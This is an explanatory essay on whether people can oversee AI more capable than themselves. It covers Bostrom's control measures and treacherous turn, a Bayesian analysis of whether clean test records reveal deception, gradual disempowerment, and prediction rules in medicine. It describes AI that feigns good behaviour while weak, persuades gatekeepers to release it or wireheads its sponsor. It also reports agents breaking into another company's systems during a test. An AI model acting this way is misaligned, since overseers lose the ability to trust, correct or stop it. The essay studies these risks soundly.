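# Would people block, ignore or obey AI that outperforms them? The record of human control over more capable machines

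## The control problem and what counts as a more capable machine

Machines outperform people at a growing number of tasks, and several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at most intellectual work. Such a machine can be blocked by law, by organised opposition or by its own maker. People can also leave it available but ignore its advice, use it under supervision, or defer to it even when someone present says it is wrong. How people will respond to AI, and whether supervision can last once the machine is the better judge, depend partly on the technology and partly on how people behave around machines. There are decades of evidence about that behaviour.

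Most writing on the subject starts with the machine and what researchers call the control problem: how can the makers of a system more capable than themselves ensure that it does what they intend? The problem existed before researchers gave it this name.

### From Turing to Good

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, raised the control problem in talks he gave in 1951. He reasoned that a machine that thinks might think better than people do. In a passage quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), he said that even if people kept the machine subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", they ought to feel greatly humbled. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* adds that Turing thought the prospect remote, though "not astronomically remote", and that he expected the machines to take control in the end. It is debatable how seriously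 he meant this. Oxford University Press (2018) reads the remarks as irony, since Turing cited *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872, and compared the danger with that of being superseded by the pig or the rat. Whether or not he was joking, Turing mentioned turning off the power but did not discuss how people would know when to do it.

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that a machine can escape control without being cleverer than anyone, if it is fast enough. If people need longer to understand what a machine is doing than the machine needs to do it, they will criticize it too late to prevent the damage. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles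 work but send the patient no signal about where the limbs are, so that a strong person falls over. An owner with a working off switch but no timely information is in a similar position. In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and the owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener concluded from this that people who cannot interfere with a machine in time should be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want. A machine that learned war from war games could win on points while losing the country if the scoring did not match what the country wanted. He also saw a contradiction in wanting a helper to be both intelligent and obedient. His example was a Greek philosopher enslaved to a less intelligent Roman; the philosopher, he thought, must often have ended up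 controlling his master. Wiener's evidence was modest and came largely from a checkers (draughts) program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training but was still clumsy in the endgame.

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, disagreed with Wiener in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives the core of his reply, which is that a machine is no genie and has no will, and that what look like its intentions are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. This is a fair answer to anyone who fears a rebellion, but it doesn't address the bottle factory, where the machine does exactly what its owner specified and ruins him anyway. Samuel also had in mind a programmer who writes the rules in advance, whereas developers of current AI systems train them on data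 and often cannot say what rules, if any, the training has produced. Samuel did not change his mind, and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a later set of comments, he still wrote of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, made the problem look urgent. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that people who quote the passage usually leave out this condition. They also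 leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good says that human survival depends on building the machine early. The condition is odd because only a machine already willing to cooperate would give honest advice on how to control it, so somebody would have to solve at least part of the problem before asking.

### Bostrom's version

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the control problem its usual modern form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He treats it as a principal–agent problem, the economists' term for the trouble that can arise when one party (the principal) appoints another (the agent) to act on its behalf. An AI project has two such problems. The first is whether the sponsor can rely on the developers, which ordinary management can handle through background checks, version control and independent auditors. The second is whether the developers can rely on the system, and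 Bostrom thinks ordinary management fails there. An employer can watch a new employee for a few months before trusting them with more responsibility, but a system that can plan might behave well during a trial because it is being tested, then turn on its makers once it is strong enough. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. If it is possible, good behavior during testing is weak evidence that a system is safe.

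He sorts the remaining options into two families. Capability control limits what the system can do, and motivation selection shapes what it wants.

*Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists the main forms of capability control. "Boxing" confines the system to a few restricted channels. Bostrom suggests even putting a metal mesh around the hardware in case the system finds a way to transmit radio signals, and he still worries that it could persuade its human gatekeeper to let it out. "Stunting" limits the system's abilities or its access to information, though a system stunted enough to be safe may not be much use. A "tripwire" shuts the system down at a sign of danger, such as an attempt to use a fake internet port that the developers planted as bait. Bostrom warns that even a tripwire that works perfectly makes nobody safer if impatient managers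 make a token change and switch the system back on.

The remaining form of capability control is to reward the system for cooperating, and Bostrom gives a numerical example. Suppose developers build a system that values only secret reward codes. The first code is worth 99% of all the utility the system can ever have, the second is worth 99% of what is then left, and so on. Suppose also that cooperating carries less than a 1% risk of losing the next code, that defecting carries at least a 2% risk, and that losing a code ends the supply. Cooperation then yields, on average, more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01% of the remaining utility, which is always slightly better than the 98% that defection yields at most, even if a successful defector seizes every code. Bostrom still has doubts about the scheme. The system might not trust its operators to deliver the codes. The operators also have to be able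 to tell whether the system's work is good, and it is uncertain whether they could do so with a system more capable than they are.

Motivation selection is also difficult. Developers could write the rules or goals down directly, but Bostrom doubts that anyone can define a word like "harm" precisely enough for a computer to act on it safely. They could give the system limited goals. They could have it work out what people would want if they thought about the matter carefully and at length, or they could start with a mind whose motives are already acceptable, such as a human one, and enhance its intelligence. Bostrom insists that whichever method they choose must work before the system becomes more powerful than the people controlling it, since nobody can add it afterwards.

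Some readers thought all this was exaggerated. The reading-group guide quotes a review by Brian Clegg, who thought Bostrom had paid too little attention to simply pulling the plug, or shutting down the power station if necessary. It also quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who sees control as an engineering problem and says that people will change the algorithm if society dislikes what an AI decides. Kelly added that, as far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision that its creators regretted, but this is no longer true after the AI agent incidents of 2026. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues in *Don’t worry about superintelligence* that it is rational to act on the assumption that people will solve the control problem, and that fear of very improbable outcomes should not delay the benefits of AI.

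Clegg is right that the plug exists, but Wiener had already granted this with his example of the ataxia patient, who has muscles but can't coordinate them. Kelly's argument is weakest in its use of the word "we". A political scientist commenting under *Superintelligence 13* objected that politics never has a single "we", only many sides with incomplete information and partly conflicting values. A particular person has to decide to pull the plug, and that person may be earning money from the machine or competing with a rival who also has one.

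### Better at what?

"More capable" can mean several things. A machine may have better judgement, meaning it is right more often than a person on the same cases. It may be faster. It may also be cheaper, so that its owner can run it on a million cases where an expert could review only a few hundred. A machine can have one of these advantages without the others. Automatic translation can be worse than a professional's and still take most of the work because it costs almost nothing. Wiener similarly argued that speed and precision let machines surpass people at a task without surpassing their intelligence.

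The distinction matters because each advantage weakens oversight differently. Oversight here means people's ability to see what a system does, judge it, and correct or stop it in time. When a machine has better judgement, an overseer who disagrees with it cannot easily tell which of them is wrong. When it is faster, her judgement may be sound but comes too late. When it is cheaper, it can produce more than she can check. Low cost also encourages delegation, which means handing decisions to a machine because it makes them better, faster or more cheaply. People can therefore delegate decisions without ever concluding that the machine has better judgement.

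Superiority can also be narrow or general. Chess programs beat everyone at chess, and calculators beat everyone at arithmetic. Bostrom reserves the word "superintelligence" for an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many very general domains, and he thinks the deeper issues arise only with machines that could replace people across the board. People overseeing a narrow machine can still notice things outside its domain that it misses, but they would have no such advantage over a generally superior system.

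Present systems fall between the two. In the 1960s Good wrote that machines were faster and more accurate at routine calculation, while people had the advantage in imagination (quoted on organism.earth). As of October 2026, that division no longer describes the best AI systems. They solve research-level mathematics problems that specialists wrote to be very hard, and some AI developers say the systems write much of their companies' software. They are less dependable on long, open-ended work. People still set the research priorities, often have to step in during tasks that would take a skilled person most of a working day, and find serious faults in the results.

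### Four levers

People can control such a machine by deciding whether to deploy it, checking its outputs, overriding it in a particular case, or switching it off.

Deciding whether to deploy a machine is the only form of control that people exercise before it starts, so the machine's speed does not interfere with it. Legislators, regulators, buyers and makers all influence the decision. Because so many parties are involved, a refusal to deploy is hard to sustain, since a competitor may go ahead when one firm or country declines.

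Checking a machine's work takes time and skill, and people who save money by using a machine are tempted to save on checking too. Overriding a machine depends on checking it. The benefit of overriding is also easy to overrate, because it helps only when the person is more likely than the machine to be right. Suppose a machine is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a supervisor, working alone, is right in 80. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, the final decisions are all hers, and 20 are wrong instead of 10. To improve on the machine's decisions, she has to know in which disagreements she is more likely to be right, perhaps because she can see something the machine has no data on.

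Switching a machine off is the crudest form of control, and the one that Turing and Clegg both cited. Someone has to know when to do it and accept the loss of whatever the machine was doing. There may also be no single switch, because a modern AI system may run on many computers in several places, which makes a coordinated shutdown difficult. In September 2026 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed an executive order on AI under which the state will consider a "kill switch". "Loss of control" is the usual term for a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop a system by any of these means.

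People also misuse the levers, in opposite directions. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is better than one's own judgement. A driver whose satnav once sent her into a traffic jam goes back to choosing her own route, and on most days gets home later as a result. Automation bias is following a machine's output despite other evidence that it is wrong, as when a driver obeys the satnav, passes a sign that says the road is closed, and ends up in a flooded lane. Experimenters have observed both. Wiener worried mostly about automation bias. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with *U.S. News & World Report*, he attributed the danger of machines getting the upper hand to "intellectual laziness" in people bamboozled by the word "machine".

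The two errors can be hard to tell from good judgment when the decision is made. A doctor who overrules a statistical formula may be averse to algorithms or may have noticed something the formula leaves out, and a pilot who trusts the autopilot may be complacent or may be right to trust it. Usually only the results of many decisions show which is true, so cases where someone counted the results deserve more weight than vivid single episodes.

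### What the cases can support

The best evidence on how people treat capable machines comes from statistical prediction in medicine, robotaxis, the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, aircraft automation, chess and Go engines, experiments in which weaker overseers judge stronger systems, and the AI agent incidents of 2026. These cases are well documented because a court, an accident investigator, a regulator or a research group had a reason to write them up. People rarely have such a reason when a machine is adopted without fuss and works. The cases are therefore not a random sample, and the share of machines that people blocked or obeyed in them doesn't show how likely each response is. They are better evidence of which responses are possible and the conditions under which each occurred.

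None of these cases involves a machine that is better than people at everything, either. This weakens the reassuring cases more than the worrying ones. People have kept control of chess engines, but that is little evidence that they could control a system that could also argue its case, conceal what it was doing or move itself to another computer. Where people failed to oversee a narrow and fairly simple machine, there is little reason to expect them to do better with a general one, unless the higher stakes made them much more careful.

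## Three predictions: suppression of the machine, suppression of its critics, gradual delegation

Forecasters disagree about whether higher stakes would make people more careful. Some expect institutions to keep AI out of important decisions until it has proved reliable, and to retain the power to remove it afterwards. Bostrom told a story in which AI builds such a good record that nobody listens to the people who still object, and the objectors turn out to be right. Other writers think people will hand over decisions one at a time, usually for good reasons and without any betrayal by the AI, until the decisions they have kept no longer matter much.

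### Slow institutions and the power to refuse

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made a detailed case that people will stay in charge. Writing in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A better AI method changes little until someone builds a product from it and organisations change how they work.
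2. Those changes take decades. They are slowest where mistakes are costly, because safety testing and regulation hold them back.
3. During the delay people learn how the systems fail, and can refuse, restrict or redesign them.
4. In most tasks that matter, AI acting alone will not be much more capable than people who use AI.
5. So people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

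The evidence for slowness is fairly good, at least up to 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on simple, decades-old techniques. One reason for the lag is that complicated models fail in ways that testers miss. The hospital software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) that seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so some of its apparent accuracy came from cases that doctors had already diagnosed.

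Where safety matters less, habits still slow the adoption of new technology. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first generating station, electricity did little for factory productivity. The gains came when owners redesigned their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

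Premise 4 is more controversial. Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. On the usual account of losing control, a more capable AI gains more power and then uses it against people. Much safety research concentrates on making a powerful AI well-meaning. They would rather stop it from getting the power, and they think this is feasible because people have always absorbed new tools into their own abilities. They concede that in chess a person working with a computer can hardly do better than defer to it, but they attribute this to the machine's speed, which they consider irrelevant in most other work. They also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. (Tests in which an AI talks people into giving money to charity do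 not settle the matter for them, since people often do that voluntarily.)

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect a person to approve every action. Where that is required, either the reviews become a formality or the business loses out to a less careful competitor that skips them. They favor methods that engineers already use on other systems: audits before and during use, monitoring that calls for a person when something looks odd, circuit breakers that stop a system at a preset limit, and permissions that give it only the access it needs. For instance, after automated trading apparently contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, regulators brought in new curbs, including circuit breakers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of this kind of control.

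*Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (Katja Grace et al., AI Impacts, 2024) says the key counterargument to its own pessimistic case is that people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software that is far better than they are, even when it makes many decisions while doing what they want. A driver who lets a satnav choose every turn still chooses the destination. This is a good reason not to panic about software in general, but a weaker reason for confidence about AI that could also recommend destinations and convince the driver that their own choice was a mistake.

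Critics have attacked several of the premises. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, and that controlling it is enough if its goals are wrong. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual effects do not show that AI resembles earlier technologies, since the effects may be gradual only at first. When factories adopted electricity, their owners had to work out how to redesign them. An AI that could plan its own introduction into a firm would remove part of the delay on which premises 2 and 3 rely.

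Narayanan and Kapoor reply in part that nobody can predict a technology's social effects from the technology alone. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they observe that AI had not been used to manipulate elections in the way many people predicted, while the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users surprised most observers. This is a fair point against confident forecasts of doom, but it also weakens premise 3, because institutions that expect the wrong harms may block the wrong systems. They acknowledge that their argument leaves out military AI and does not look beyond a world in which AI is much more advanced than today but not "superintelligent", a notion they consider incoherent as usually described. Bostrom's argument is mostly about what happens beyond that point.

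### Bostrom's story

In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes how careful and well-informed people might release a dangerous AI. In his scenario, AI at first runs trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles. It mostly works, but a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone fires at civilians. Investigators blame the systems' poor judgement. Some people call for tighter regulation. Others want smarter systems that would make fewer mistakes, and a growing industry is keen to build them.

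The smarter systems are safer. Cars have fewer accidents, and military robots that aim better cause less collateral damage. People conclude from this data that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is, and those still predicting disaster can answer only with arguments.

Then a research group makes progress on general machine intelligence. It tests its "seed AI", a system meant to improve itself, in a sandbox (a closed environment that should prevent it from doing harm). The AI behaves well, and inspires more confidence as its intelligence increases. Doubters are now in a weak position, because alarmists' past predictions of terrible harm have all proved wrong and the trend in the data is against them. Large industries have money at stake, governments see the technology as vital to their economies and armies, and prestigious scientists have built careers on it. Researchers who have waited decades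 for a breakthrough are not going to stop just before it arrives. The developers have also carried out some safety rituals, which make them look responsible without slowing them much, and the sandbox results are as good as they could be, so they go ahead. Once the AI is strong enough that opposition no longer matters, it turns on them and pursues its own goals.

The doubters in the story can speak freely, but people have stopped believing them. The British Post Office went much further when it prosecuted subpostmasters based on its Horizon accounts. Still, disbelief may be harder to guard against, because everyone who dismisses the warning has a respectable reason.

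As an argument, the story comes to this:

1. People judge the next AI system by the record of earlier ones.
2. While AI is weak, making it smarter makes it safer, so the record improves.
3. A good record attracts money and careers to deployment and discredits people who warn against it.
4. An AI that can plan, and whose goals conflict with its makers', will also behave well while it is weak.
5. So the record will look good whether or not the next system is dangerous, and people will learn which it was too late to act.

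The first three premises are largely about people and industries, and can be tested against the history of other machines. Testing premise 4 requires evidence from AI systems that can plan.

Bostrom warns against reading the treacherous turn too narrowly. An AI might deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who took it apart would trust its successor more. An AI might also have nothing to hide at first. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. For years the best way to do this is to be useful, so anyone who tests the system and finds it sincerely helpful is correct. Later it becomes intelligent enough to see that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more completely.

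### What a clean record proves

Much depends on premise 4, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before any testing, that a system is deceptive, and that a harmless system never misbehaves. Testers run the system 1,000 times and see nothing wrong. If a deceptive system also behaves perfectly while it is weak, both kinds of system were certain to pass, so the chance of deception is still 10% and would remain 10% after a million clean runs.

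Now suppose that a deceptive system slips once in 1,000 runs on average, and that each run is independent of the others. Its chance of getting through 1,000 runs without a slip is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

(0.10 × 0.37) ÷ (0.10 × 0.37 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.04

so the clean record has lowered the chance of deception from 10% to about 4%. Other slip rates give very different answers:

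| How often a deceptive system slips | Chance of deception after 1,000 clean runs | After 10,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 10% |
| Once in 100,000 runs | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Once in 10,000 runs | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| Once in 1,000 runs | 3.9% | under 0.001% |

A long clean record can therefore be very strong evidence, weak evidence or no evidence at all, depending on how often a deceptive system would give itself away. Testers cannot tell which from the record alone, so they need some independent estimate of that rate.

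A clean record can even be evidence of deception. Suppose that a harmless system makes an innocent mistake once in 1,000 runs on average, while a deceptive one is careful enough never to make one. If the chance of deception starts at 10%, 1,000 clean runs raise it to about 23%. The case is contrived, but it shows why a spotless record should not automatically reassure anyone.

The table also assumes there is already something to detect, so it does not apply to the AI that has not yet thought of the electrodes. To rule out that case, testers would have to know how the system would behave once it was more intelligent or had more options, and they can learn little about this by running the present system in a sandbox.

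### Danaher's objection

If a deceptive system never gives itself away, no amount of good behaviour is evidence that a system is safe. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the legal scholar John Danaher thinks this implication may be reason enough to reject the argument.

Danaher's comparison comes from the philosophy of religion. An old argument against the existence of God starts from suffering that seems pointless, such as that of a deer dying alone in a forest fire. The suffering probably is pointless, the argument goes, and a good and all-powerful God would not allow it. Sceptical theists reject this inference, saying that God knows far more than people do and may have reasons they cannot grasp. Danaher sees the same reasoning in Bostrom. When testers say that an AI seems safe and so probably is, Bostrom answers that it may be following a longer-term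 plan than they can understand.

Anyone who accepts this reasoning in one case will find it hard to reject in others. If a sceptical theist found a child tied to a tree and bleeding, she would have no clear reason to intervene, because on her view apparently pointless suffering may serve some unknown greater good. Likewise, if an AI can hide both its goals and its abilities, an existing AI may already be doing so. Danaher's examples in 2015 were Google's self-driving car and Watson, the IBM system that competed on a quiz show, either of which might be waiting for a chance to act on hidden goals.

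Danaher draws two opposite arguments from this. The first is a reductio, which holds that people should abandon or revise the idea of the treacherous turn because it commits them to absurd beliefs. Engineers successfully rely on past performance all the time, and he suggests that doubting it here is like Hume's doubt that the sun will rise tomorrow, which is logically sound but rightly ignored by everybody. The second argument accepts Bostrom's reasoning and concludes that he is not worried enough, and that people should shut down all AI research and hope no existing system has already crossed the threshold. Danaher does not settle on either argument, but he gives one reason to prefer the second. A few observations of an AI in an artificial test environment are much weaker evidence than a theist has about God, who supposedly made everything she has ever seen.

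The reductio works only against someone who sets the slip rate at zero for every system, whatever else is known about it, not against suspicion in general. A system that can recognise a test and gain something by passing it is more like a job applicant than like the sun, which has nothing to gain from people's expectations. Nobody thinks it absurd to discount an applicant's good behaviour at an interview. AI Impacts quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how bad this position can be for a weak judge, such as an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must choose an adult to run it. Interviews, work trials and references will not tell him much, because a dishonest candidate can do well in all of them.

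There was also other evidence about Watson, since its engineers had no reason to think it could form long-term plans. Suspicion can reasonably grow with a system's ability to plan and to tell a test from real use. Bostrom thinks there may be a chance to catch deception after an AI first thinks of deceiving its makers and before it learns to hide the thought. He doubts that this period would last long, and as Danaher remarks, nobody has been watching for it.

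### Barnett's objection

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, made a more empirical objection when OpenAI's GPT-4 was one of the leading language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots). Bostrom expected trouble from general systems, and Barnett argues that language models are general. They can explain what an off switch is and what would happen if someone used it, yet they do not try to prevent that. They follow instructions, and he sees no sign that they do so as part of a plan to gain power later. He argues that people who found Bostrom's story convincing should now be noticeably less worried, because the general AI in that story was only pretending to cooperate while in the sandbox. He does not claim that this solves the problem for much more intelligent systems.

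A defender of Bostrom's argument replied that a treacherous turn doesn't require an AI to be pretending now, as the example of the happy sponsor shows. He also thought language models were the wrong test, because the danger comes from good agents and language models were poor ones. They had broad knowledge but were bad at pursuing a goal over a long time in a changing environment. He accepted part of Barnett's point. AI developers had built systems with broad knowledge before building good agents, which he considered better news than the reverse because it gave researchers time to study systems that could not yet do much harm.

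Barnett answered that people can build AI that accepts correction, if it is easy to build and competes well with the dangerous kind. He expected systems to become better agents over the following years while remaining about as easy to correct. His critic expected trouble to start at about the point where systems became really good agents, and suspected that no observation could settle the disagreement before then.

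Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* reports that in 2026, after these predictions were made, AI agents at OpenAI broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a cybersecurity test. This counts against Barnett's hope that better agents would be no harder to control. It doesn't fit Bostrom's story very well either, because there the AI behaves until nobody can stop it, and these agents misbehaved while people could still stop them. In the table's terms, at least some present systems slip. This is only limited reassurance, because an AI that never slipped would not appear in any incident report.

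### Delegation without deceit

An AI does not have to deceive anyone for people to lose control. AI Impacts sets out what Grace and her co-authors call the argument from inferiority, in these steps:

1. AI systems will become much more competent than people at making decisions.
2. So people will probably give AI most of the decisions where competence matters.
3. AI systems will often also be able to make decisions that nobody gave them, because they are good enough to manipulate situations.
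4. If AI systems make most decisions, people will lose control of the future.
5. If people do not control the future, it will be bad by human values.

Step 3 involves manipulation, but the rest of the argument doesn't need it. The same reasoning may also work if the AI is only cheaper or faster than people, not wiser. Step 4 is the weak point. An owner who delegates most of her decisions to a good manager still controls her company as long as she can tell whether he is doing well and can replace him if he isn't. She loses control if she loses either ability.

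Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a similar argument in 2014. His *Three impacts of machine intelligence* predicts much faster economic growth, a fall in human wages, probably to very low levels, and a future that human values will not shape alone. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, he writes that direct human control becomes increasingly difficult when machines do nearly all productive work, including management, investment and the design of new machines. He has since illustrated the difficulty with an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and gives a reason that no physicist can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it turns out well, or they can refuse everything they do not understand. If they refuse, they permanently give up much of what the AI could do for them, and a rival laboratory may be less strict.

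*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument from single decisions to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and, perhaps more importantly, because these systems depend on people. A customer can buy coffee because somebody needs her work and pays her for it. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and citizens who mostly obey the law without being forced, so even autocrats have had reasons to educate people and keep them fairly content. If machines did the work, fought the wars and paid the taxes, people could still vote, but a government would lose much of its reason to care what they wanted.

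Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why this could happen without anyone choosing it. A firm that insists on strict human oversight may lose to one that lets AI decide faster. Firms can copy an AI in a moment, while an expert takes years to train. Employers pay taxes on human labour and follow many rules about it, few of which apply to AI. People also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over. That loss matters especially for oversight, because a generation that never learned a job will find it hard to check a machine that does it.

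Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people are comfortable and perhaps richer than ever, through investments or government payments, but have less and less influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Relative disempowerment could turn into absolute disempowerment, and prosperity would make the change harder to notice. Governments might step in, but companies that profit from replacing people would use some of the profits to influence governments and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping this.

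David Krueger, one of the co-authors, thinks the process is under way. In the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), he says people already delegate life-or-death decisions to AI, including "who to kill in a war". CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) begins its account of gradual disempowerment with a lower-stakes example, the digital assistants that large technology companies now seem to release almost daily.

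The argument shares a weakness with most long forecasts. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while firms and governments still needed people for much of their work, people would keep their leverage.

The predictions also differ on how competition affects oversight. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict oversight to lose to competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be worth using, and they expect regulation to deal with companies that leave others to bear the harm from their errors. Both could be right, in different industries. Oversight may save a firm more money than it costs when errors are quick, visible and easy to blame on someone, as when a car hits a pedestrian. But a firm that checks less may do better for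 years if the harm is slow and spread over many people, as when hiring software turns away good applicants who never learn why.

### Who checks the AI that builds AI?

AI companies are among the firms delegating fastest, by their own account. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code merged into its software in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September 2026 it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI said the same month that it had an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities.

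These figures need some caution because the companies sell AI and benefit from impressive numbers, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude led. The share of code written by AI also doesn't show how much of the judgement was AI's, since a person may still have decided what the code should do. Even so, a rise from a few percent to four fifths in little more than a year is faster than the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. They might reply that writing software is not normally safety-critical. That is true in most firms, but some of these companies' software is used to build the next generation of AI.

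Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, worries that engineers will become "rubber stamps" because they cannot check in time what AI agents have done. If the amount of code triples and the number of reviewers stays the same, each change gets a third of the attention it did before, and an engineer who has approved several hundred good changes in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely. Cao suggests to Cybernews that a better measure of oversight is how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it is. The share of code that AI writes does not measure this, and a firm could approve every change by hand and still be slow to notice serious problems.

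Narayanan and Kapoor, who are among the optimists, agree with the pessimists that a person who must approve everything ends up as a rubber stamp. They think audits, monitoring and limits on access can keep AI under control instead. But those methods still need someone who can tell a good result from a bad one and will act on the difference. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives deferring to AI on most or all of the big decisions in running a company. Those executives would still have the authority to overrule the AI, but they might have little idea when to use it.

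## Statistical prediction in medicine: a better method that was ignored

For most of a century, doctors and psychologists have had simple formulas that predict some outcomes at least as well as their own judgment, and full authority to overrule the formulas. Nobody banned them, but most of the professionals who could have used them did not use them.

### How a rule works

A statistical prediction rule takes a few facts about a person, gives each one a fixed weight and adds them up to estimate how likely something is. Doctors usually call it a clinical prediction rule. Cowley, Farewell and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, give an example that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. The score starts at −2.28. Add 1.27 if the patient is female, 0.65 if she has had this problem or motion sickness before,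 0.72 if she doesn't smoke, and 0.78 if she will take opioids after the operation. If the total is s, then

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

A woman who doesn't smoke, will take opioids and has no history of nausea scores −2.28 + 1.27 + 0.72 + 0.78 = 0.49, which gives a probability of 62%. A patient with none of the four risk factors has a probability of 9%. (Cowley and colleagues print the constant without its minus sign, but that would give the patient with no risk factors a 91% chance of being sick.)

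Researchers usually get the weights by fitting the formula to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. Some cruder rules just count the risk factors. Either way, two people with the same answers always get the same prediction, whereas a doctor who saw them on different days might give them different ones.

### Seventy years of comparisons

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 released prisoners by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. To predict whether each man would succeed on parole, Burgess listed 21 facts about him, such as his age and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count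 at predicting who would succeed, but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count covered everyone.

Two later studies were worse for the experts. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted students' grades from an aptitude test and their school record. The counsellors had both of these, plus several more tests, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview with each student. Their predictions were only as accurate as the equation's for women, and less accurate for men. In 1941 Wittman had tested a 30-item scale for predicting how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff identified 52%. Many of the items were psychiatrists' own impressions, including whether a patient had an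 "anal" or "oral" character. Psychiatrists already used much of this kind of evidence, so the scale's advantage lay in how it combined it.

In a 1954 book, Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of a statistical rule. Once a statistical error in one study was found and corrected, the rule was at least as accurate as the clinicians in every study. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work, credits him with treating both sides of the argument fairly, but many clinicians reacted with hostility.

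Further research mostly confirmed what he had found. William Grove and his colleagues gathered 136 studies of medical, psychological and other predictions, which they published in full in 2000. They counted a win only if the difference was large enough to matter, such as 60% of predictions correct against 50%. By that standard:

| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The rule was more accurate | 64 | 47% |
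| About equal | 64 | 47% |
| The clinicians were more accurate | 8 | 6% |

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, reviewed 136 studies and found that the rules were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. The clinicians' training and experience made little difference. Grove had hoped to find areas in which clinicians did better, but the eight studies in which they did had nothing obvious in common. In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had more information than the rule.

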